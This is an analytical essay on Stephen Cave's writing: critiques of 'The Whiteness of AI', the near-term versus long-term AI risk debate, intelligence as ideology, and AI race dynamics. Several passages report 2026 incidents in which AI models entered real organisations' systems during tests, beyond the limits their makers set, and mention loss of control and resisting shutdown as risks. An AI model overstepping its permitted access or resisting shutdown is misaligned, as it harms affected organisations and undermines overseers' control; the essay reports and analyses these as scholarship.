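Cave and Dihal took their evidence on stock images from two Google searches on 13 April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. The search for "artificial intelligence" returned mostly brains and circuits. They found four pictures in which they could see race, two of White human hands and two of white robots. The search for "artificial intelligence robot" returned many more white machines, though adding the word "robot" made that likely. Two pages of results from one day are a small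 sample, and in the first search the claim depends partly on counting white robots as White.

"The Whiteness of AI" lists well-known examples from film and television, including the Terminator, the replicants of *Blade Runner*, Ava in *Ex Machina* and the voices of HAL and Samantha, and mentions *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent exceptions. The list is persuasive, because it would be hard to name as many famous Black or Asian AIs from Hollywood. But Cave and Dihal picked the examples themselves and did not do a systematic count, as Cave's later study of AI's makers on screen did. They openly call their methods qualitative, and quote a scholar who says that studying whiteness means working with evidence "more interpretive than tangible".

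### Why AI might be White

The simplest explanation is that White designers and film-makers treat Whiteness as the normal way to look human and reproduce it without noticing. Cave and Dihal accept this but think it explains too little, because the same industries have often made aliens non-White. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature, and critics saw Jar Jar Binks of *Star Wars* as a West Indian one. If White creators can imagine aliens as non-White, they could do the same with machines, so the reason they don't must have something to do with AI.

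Cave and Dihal's main explanation is that people expect AI to have qualities that the White racial frame reserves for White people. Europeans justified colonial rule by claiming to be more intelligent, and universities and the professions long kept people of colour out. People imagine AI as intelligent, able to do a lawyer's or doctor's job, and powerful enough to take over, so someone who has absorbed the frame will imagine it as White.

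An experiment published five years later supports the part about professional work. He, Zhang and Barfield (2025), in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, asked 421 Americans to choose a robot for each of four settings. Each time they could pick from four human skin tones, silver and teal:

| Setting | Lightest skin tone | Darkest skin tone | Silver or teal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 28% | 4% | 45% |
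| Home tutoring | 24% | 7% | 55% |
| Construction site | 9% | 19% | 53% |
| Sports field | 8% | 20% | 49% |

People linked light skin with medicine and teaching, and dark skin with physical work, even when the worker was a robot. Only 17% of White participants chose the lightest robot for the hospital, the lowest share of any group, compared with 38% of Asian participants. This finding does not refute Cave and Dihal, because a whole society can absorb Feagin's frame, but it makes it harder to explain White machines by what White people in particular imagine.

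The part about power is weaker. Cave and Dihal say it is "unimaginable to a White audience" that Black machines will surpass them, because White people expect their conquerors to be superior versions of themselves. Yet White audiences could clearly imagine a powerful enemy who was not White. Ming is a powerful tyrant, and Cave and Dihal themselves say that early science fiction expressed fear of the "Yellow Peril" through invaders who looked East Asian.

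Cave and Dihal's last explanation is that White machines make possible a utopia without people of colour. Ease is one of the four hopes they had found in stories about AI, and in real life working-class women of colour do much of the work that gives richer people their leisure. White robots would let a White family have servants without ever having to deal with people of another race. They cite the media scholar Jennifer Rhee, who found that advertisements for household robots show White middle-class families at leisure and leave out the women who now do the housework. The advertisements are evidence that people of colour are missing from this future, but not that anyone wanted them gone.

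Sparrow says that the role of servant could also make people think of robots as Black, because the word "robot" comes from a Czech word for a worker or slave and stories of robot revolts draw on fears about slavery. He writes that modern robots have "White bodies but servile (read 'Black') souls", and that only experiments can show which matters more to the people who meet them.

White plastic also has more mundane explanations. Companies have said that they make home robots white to match people's decor, according to ISPR's *Study* (2018). Sparrow suspects that engineers want their machines to look futuristic, like the smooth white and silver designs of classic science fiction. But he thinks that style also has a racial meaning, because the spotless future it depicted had no place for people of colour.

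Ordinary casting might explain why the human actors who play AIs are White, which decor and futurism cannot. A film industry that gives most leading roles to White actors will also give them most of the AI roles. To rule this out, Cave and Dihal would have needed to compare AI characters with the human characters in the same films, but they compared the AIs only with a few aliens.

### The suggested harms

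Cave and Dihal suggested three ways in which White portrayals of AI could do damage:

| Suggested harm | Support in the article | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The images strengthen the link between Whiteness and intelligence, and so influence who enters the field and who gets hired | Reasoning from the authors' earlier papers, with no test of what the images do | Argued |
| People trust a White machine over a person of colour | Evidence that people tend to favour automated advice in general | Conjecture, introduced with "we might speculate" |
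| Public debate concentrates on what AI will do to White middle-class men | The common claim that the next wave of automation threatens white-collar jobs | Argued from an example |

They said that all three needed further investigation. The University of Cambridge's press release was less cautious. It quoted Dihal as predicting that people of colour will have a harder time building careers in AI because it seems White. The article says only that biased portrayals "could contribute" to a racially uniform workforce. The press release also said that every non-abstract search result was white or had Caucasian features, without mentioning that the first search had produced only four relevant pictures. VentureBeat covered the article on the day it was published, quoted no critics, and repeated the claim that the Black and Asian robots had both received twice as much dehumanising language.

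### Park's reply and the diversity dilemma

The philosopher Shelley Park agreed with much of the article but thought it simplified Whiteness. In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) pointed out that male engineers who build robots like Sophia are making idealised daughters, wives and secretaries rather than copies of themselves. Sophia's creator, David Hanson, has said that he based her features partly on Audrey Hepburn and his own wife. Park also noticed that 14 of the 18 robots in Cave and Dihal's second image search looked like men deep in thought, while the products that companies sell are mostly friendly and feminine.

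Park next challenged the main explanation, that AI is White because people associate Whiteness with intelligence. If so, White machines ought to be intelligent, but many in films are childlike robots that understand little or old ones that are losing their memory. Park even doubted that the Terminator counts as an ideal of Whiteness, since he is a brutal killer who comes out of the shadows to attack a White mother. She also argued that diverse casting would not solve the problem, because Darth Vader, who has a Black actor's voice, and Kyoko in *Ex Machina*, a silent Asian servant, both fit old racist stories.

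Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, accepted all three of her general points but argued that Western culture treats White people as universal humans. A White character can therefore be a hero, a genius, a fool or a thug and still represent only himself, while a character of colour represents a whole group and gets only the roles that fit its stereotype. They concluded that White machines can be stupid or wicked, but a machine that is brilliant, powerful and fully human will nearly always be White. They still counted the Terminator as evidence for their view, arguing that his sculpted body represents the mind's control over the flesh and that he needs to pass as White to carry out his missions.

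The reply accounts for Park's examples but changes the claim. In 2020, Cave and Dihal explained a machine's Whiteness by its intelligence, so an unintelligent White robot was a problem for their theory. After the reply, any White robot fits the theory, and only powerful machines of colour can be evidence against it. Cave and Dihal name two, Maeve in *Westworld* and the android soldier played by Anthony Mackie in *Outside the Wire* (2021), and treat them as welcome exceptions. Someone would have to count such characters to find out whether they are still exceptions.

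Their reply also discussed a dilemma from Sparrow's *Robotics has a race problem*. If designers keep making White machines, they exclude everyone else. But most of these machines are servants, so giving them dark skin would repeat the old racist idea that dark-skinned people should serve.

Cave and Dihal discussed three remedies. Designers could make machines that do not look human, or at least have no race. People might trust these machines less, because participants in one study felt closer to a chatbot that shared their race, and the effect was especially strong for Black participants. Writers could attack the stereotype openly, as *Westworld* does when Maeve escapes her role as a brothel madam and leads a revolt. Or they could portray the powerful and intelligent machines as people of colour. The results from He and colleagues support the first option more strongly than Cave and Dihal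 did. About half of all choices were silver or teal, although these were only two of the six colours, so customers may not mind a robot without a human skin tone.

### *Ex Machina* and *Quillette*

A commentary published in the same journal in 2022 accepted the overall finding but objected to the use of *Ex Machina*. Cave and Dihal had illustrated their article with a picture of Ava, an android played by a White actress. However, her inventor is played by a Hispanic actor, Oscar Isaac, and the White programmer is a dupe whom she leaves locked in the building. The film has at least seven female androids, three of them clearly not White, and Ava completes her body with skin from an Asian one.

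Cave and Dihal do not seem to have replied to this, but in their earlier answer to Park they described a racial hierarchy of three androids in the film, in which Ava is eloquent and passes as human, Kyoko cannot speak, and Jasmine, a Black android, has no head. That is a good answer to the complaint about numbers, because the White machine can still have the best part in a varied cast. But their description leaves out another Asian android, who demands her freedom and smashes her own arms against the glass. It also does not explain why a story about White technological genius would have a Hispanic genius.

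*The White of the AI*, published in 2021 by *Quillette*, an online magazine often critical of progressive academics, rejected the whole approach. It counted 39 images in *The Whiteness of AI* and noted that the 18 from the second search showed fewer than ten different robots. It said that a white plastic robot suggests race about as much as "a white bathtub or a white fridge", and that illustrators use white because it stands out against their usual blue backgrounds. It accused Cave and Dihal of leaving out Hiroshi Ishiguro's Japanese androids because they didn't fit. It also argued that AI can hardly be keeping people of colour out when so many Indian and Chinese researchers work in it.

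The criticism of the sample is fair, and the studies of robot colour give some support to the remark about fridges. But *Quillette* treated the pictures as the only evidence and never mentioned the experiments on how people treat racialised robots. It also complained that the article omitted *Westworld* and the Pepper robot, but the article discusses both. The point about researchers counts against the idea that White images keep people out of AI, but not against the claim that the images are White. Cave and Dihal do not seem to have replied to *Quillette* either.

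## Near-term and long-term risk in Cave's writing

"The Whiteness of AI" argues, among other things, that public debate worries about the wrong people. Cave had already joined a related dispute over whether researchers should focus on the harms AI does now or on those that more powerful systems might do later.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described two sets of concerns. Near-term concerns are "immediate or imminent challenges", such as privacy and algorithmic bias. Long-term concerns, such as the risk that AI will develop broad superhuman capabilities, are less certain. Each set has its own community of researchers, and people often treat the two as unconnected, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called a mistake. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the article was a two-page comment invited by the new journal *Nature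 Machine Intelligence*.

### Connections in both directions

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people worried about the long term have reason to look at present problems, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect later outcomes. For example, if software that advises judges on parole is a neural network, nobody can easily tell why it gave a prisoner a high risk score, or whether it used a stand-in for race. Engineers would have the same trouble finding out what a much more capable system was trying to do. Better ways of inspecting the parole software might therefore help with later systems, as might a law giving outsiders the right to inspect it.

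Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that people working on present harms could in turn use the long-termists' forecasts and contingency plans. For instance, a regulator writing rules for hiring software should ask what would happen if most employers relied on one company's model, since a single flaw could then lead all of them to reject the same people.

Their references covered both long-term and near-term risk, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a report by the AI Now Institute on the near-term social effects of AI. One reference, a 2016 paper on accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues, addressed both by using the example of an ordinary cleaning robot to study mistakes that would matter far more in a powerful machine.

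The argument gives each group a good reason to read the other's work, but it doesn't show how a funder should divide a budget. Some of the connections are also weak. For example, correcting biased data in a hiring program wouldn't stop another system from resisting shutdown. Overstating the similarities could lead people to think that work on one problem also solves the other.

### What the labels mix together

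In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate differences, each a matter of degree. Whittlestone worked at CFI, so this was partly a disagreement among colleagues.

A case from 2026 shows what they meant. Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests. On the four dimensions, the case comes out like this:

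| Dimension | What it asks | The 2026 intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the concern involve existing AI or much more advanced AI? | Existing AI |
| Impacts | Do the effects come now or far in the future? | Now, for the organisations affected |
| Certainty | Is the problem well understood or speculative? | The intrusions happened, but what they imply about stronger systems is uncertain |
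| Extremity | Does the concern cover harm of any size, or mainly very large harm? | Limited harm so far, but a more capable system could do much more |

The intrusions are a near-term concern by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition, because they have already happened. Yet in 2019 a machine exceeding the limits its makers had set was a standard long-term worry. The definition also mixes how soon a problem arises with how well it is understood. As quoted by Prunkl and Whittlestone, it describes near-term challenges as immediate and having "fairly clear players and parameters", so it has no obvious place for the intrusions, which are immediate but poorly understood. The intrusions also support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's main point, since people who had studied such behaviour as a distant possibility were able to contribute when it occurred.

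Careless use of the labels has led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon, and so was no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for the threat did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

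A two-way split can also hide whatever falls in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone said their own research was mostly about the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, such as unjust algorithms that make inequality irreversible. An essay from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. The reason is the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't predict a technology's effects while it is new and often can't change them once they are clear. Between those points there may be a period when people can foresee the effects and still change them.

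### Whether attention to one risk costs the other

Better labels would not satisfy people who think talk of distant dangers harms those AI is already hurting. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called warnings about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quoted her as an example of the "presentists", who want attention to focus on existing and near-term AI. He called their opponents "futurists".

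Baum's account of the futurists shows why the complaint is serious. Many of them hold that all lives count equally, including future ones, and that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. On this view, even a small chance that AI will kill everyone outweighs almost any present harm. Baum applied the argument to racial bias in the software that courts use to evaluate criminals, which would matter little unless it affected humanity's long-term future. He noted the irony that the same belief in equality leads other people to oppose racial bias. Anyone who fully accepts the futurist argument will want most of the effort to go to long-term risks, however many connections Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh find between those and near-term ones.

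AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, linked this reasoning to funding in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and OpenAI had launched grants for work on the safety of superhuman systems.

The Future of Life Institute (2018) had denied that the two fields compete. It described their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". It added that the fields attract largely different researchers, since people who care mainly about social justice will probably study bias, while those who care mainly about the distant future will study superintelligence.

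That may well be right about money and researchers. Open Philanthropy's spending doesn't refute it, because a donor worried about extinction might never have paid for work on bias. It is less convincing about politics, because a parliament has limited time for AI bills and the two kinds of risk compete for it. But the spending figures don't show that present harms have lost out in politics either.

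The quarrel got worse in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety. Sætra and Danaher reported that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker were among the many experts who attacked both. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher recommended separating the evaluation of a risk from the politics of risk. For example, an AI company may gain when people discuss superintelligence instead of the company's conduct, but superintelligence may still be dangerous.

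In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the two groups cooperate without settling their argument. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Both groups could support a law requiring companies to report incidents like the 2026 intrusions, one because of the victims and the other because of what the incidents suggest about future systems. Stix and Maas claimed only that this would work on certain issues. Such an agreement would not help a regulator with one vacancy decide whether to hire a specialist in discrimination or one in loss of control.

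### The history of intelligence

Cave has also tried to explain why people fear superior machines. *Intelligence* (Cave, 2017), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, began with the 11-Plus, an IQ test he took as a child that decided which kind of secondary school English children went to. He argued that calling someone intelligent has always been a judgment on what they are allowed to do, and that people have justified what they do to others by calling them unintelligent.

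He traced this back to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and to Aristotle, who argued that their reason entitled educated men to rule over women, slaves and animals. Kant held that beings without reason have value only as means. European colonisers claimed that the peoples they conquered were not intelligent enough to govern themselves. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton founded both mental measurement and eugenics, which aimed to improve a population by controlling who has children. Cave wrote that the authorities later sterilised vast numbers of women who had scored badly on intelligence tests, 20,000 of them in California alone. He suggested that, given this history, it was no wonder that the prospect of "super-smart robots fills us with dread".

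Cave (2020) was more careful in *The Problem with Intelligence* than in the essay, which had suggested an unbroken line of thought from Aristotle to the present. He wrote that Aristotle's view was "far from predominant" for the next two thousand years, because Christians valued piety more and rulers claimed power by birth or divine right. The view revived in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonisers wanted a justification for conquest. American psychologists in the eugenics movement then popularised the idea of intelligence. One of them, Carl Brigham, used US Army recruits' test results to rank races, and later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

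Cave suggested five ways this history might still affect the debate about AI. People may overrate intelligence, and a cult of brilliance may keep women and Black people out of the field. People may also expect AI to solve climate change, and so feel less need to cut their consumption. They may worry more about lawyers' jobs than about poorer people. And they may fear superintelligence because their culture has taught them that the clever rule the less clever.

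Cave's example of overrating intelligence was a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two others called everything civilisation offers "a product of human intelligence". Hawking later opened CFI and Russell led its work at Berkeley, so Cave was criticising two of the centre's best-known supporters. He replied that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom or altruism, and that the claim is true only if "intelligence" covers every human talent.

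Crawford had noticed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. Cave argued that they have the most to lose, since a claim to superior intelligence has long justified their position. In his view, a cleverer machine would force them to give up either that position or the belief behind it. This may help explain who speaks loudest, but such men also run most technology companies and would probably be loud about any technology. The fear also extends beyond them, since the uprising scenario worried nearly half the respondents in Cave's 2019 survey.

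Even if Cave is right about where the fear comes from, it could still be justified. The usual argument for taking superintelligence seriously is that a very capable system might pursue goals nobody intended and be hard to stop. That argument doesn't depend on the belief that the clever have a right to rule. But Cave's history does make widespread dread weaker evidence of danger. If people would dread clever machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, the case has to rest on arguments and tests.

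In Cave's account, intelligence was mostly an excuse for people who thought themselves superior to conquer and enslave others. His history is therefore better evidence of what the owners of a powerful machine might feel entitled to do than of what the machine would do by itself. Someone could still use the same history to support the fear, because those who thought themselves superior did conquer and enslave others.

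In the 2020 paper, Cave called the fear "understandable" and never said it was groundless. He went further in the abstract of a talk for Science of Intelligence, a German research group, saying that the history "is distorting the current debate", including through the fear of superintelligence. He would need an independent estimate of the risk's size to show a distortion, and history can't provide one. At a Cambridge talk in July 2019, he said that the real impact of AI falls disproportionately on people who are already marginalised (Parrish and McNeil, 2019, *Stephen Cave contemplates “Intelligence as Ideology”*). That could be true even if superintelligence is a serious danger.

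### The AI race

Cave took one large-scale risk, an AI race, seriously from early on. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the prize-winning paper that Cambridge later linked to OpenAI's Charter, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned against both racing and the habit of talking about a race. Such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes other countries look like enemies and cooperation look naive. In a real race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict becomes more likely. Winning would be dangerous too, since it could give one company or country great power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed how researchers could respond, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage cooperation.

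Talk of an AI race has since become much more prominent. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to human-level general AI. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), also at Cambridge, published essays against treating AI as a zero-sum competition. The contributors warned that the idea of a race can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made much the same point eight years earlier, evidently with little effect on politicians. It is hard to say how much the talk itself has contributed to a race because, as they acknowledged from the start, it also reflected real competition for researchers and between states.

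Later work on races supports their warning about corner-cutting, but only under some conditions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* mathematically models two rival states, one of which lags behind the other. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, it takes the risk while still behind. The level of hostility is therefore crucial, and talk of a race could plausibly raise it.

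Katzke and Futerman (2025) argued that a race to superintelligence would make war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. But they concluded that states can cooperate, because each would prefer restraint if it could be confident that the other would hold back too. This makes the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), however, includes the view that moving fast could help stability.

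In 2026 the warning about talk of a race looks the best supported of the three. The evidence on corner-cutting is suggestive at most. For example, Anthropic's models reached real systems because of a misconfigured test. Haste makes such mistakes more likely, but they also happen without it. The warning about winning the race remains untested because nobody has won it.

### Cave's public statements on risk

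Cave gave his most detailed views on policy on 13 January 2021, in evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). The government's risk assessment at the time listed cyberattacks and disinformation alongside dangers such as flooding. Cave said this was the wrong way to treat a technology as general as steam or electricity. He said a similar committee two hundred years earlier might have worried about exploding engines and missed the industrialisation of warfare, the growth of cities and the creation of a new working class.

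He recommended starting from the outcomes the country wants to avoid, such as civil unrest, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the failure of democracy, and asking how AI might contribute to each. Speaking a week after the storming of the US Capitol, he asked the committee to imagine the same online disinformation in a country where driverless lorries had put a few million drivers out of work. He also warned that automating hospitals or the energy grid could make them harder to understand and oversee. He said people risk manipulation and loss of privacy if they trust AI too much, and may turn down useful medicine if they fear it too much.

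This approach offers a practical way to avoid the divide between near-term and long-term risk, because a planner who starts from a bad outcome can consider both kinds of cause. Cave's own examples were all near-term, however, and another witness, the journalist John Thornhill, raised the dispute about existential risk. Cave told the committee that contemporary AI was much closer to "big data" than to the Terminator, which was reasonable in 2021 but fits the agents of 2026 much less well.

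His later statements are broader. *The age of AI*, the University of Cambridge's notice for a talk he gave in 2023, mentions fears of algorithmic bias, mass unemployment and an arms race between great powers, and says he will explain why some myths about AI are "as dangerous as the technology itself". That November, at the launch of ITH, he called for early research on worst cases. In Stewardship Commons' *Stephen Cave on making AI work for us, not against us*, a conversation from April 2025, he discussed AI's opportunities and challenges and returned to intelligence testing and eugenics.

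Cave's colleagues have been more direct about extinction. Price (2023) objected to press coverage that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical", and that October Price and Connelly (2023) published *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* in *Nature*. According to Metacast's *Human extinction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh has written an article on what could cause human extinction and how likely it is. Cave signed none of these pieces, and CFI's research on extreme risks doesn't reveal his own opinion. He does not seem to have said publicly how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, when he expects superhuman machines, or what he makes of the 2026 intrusions.
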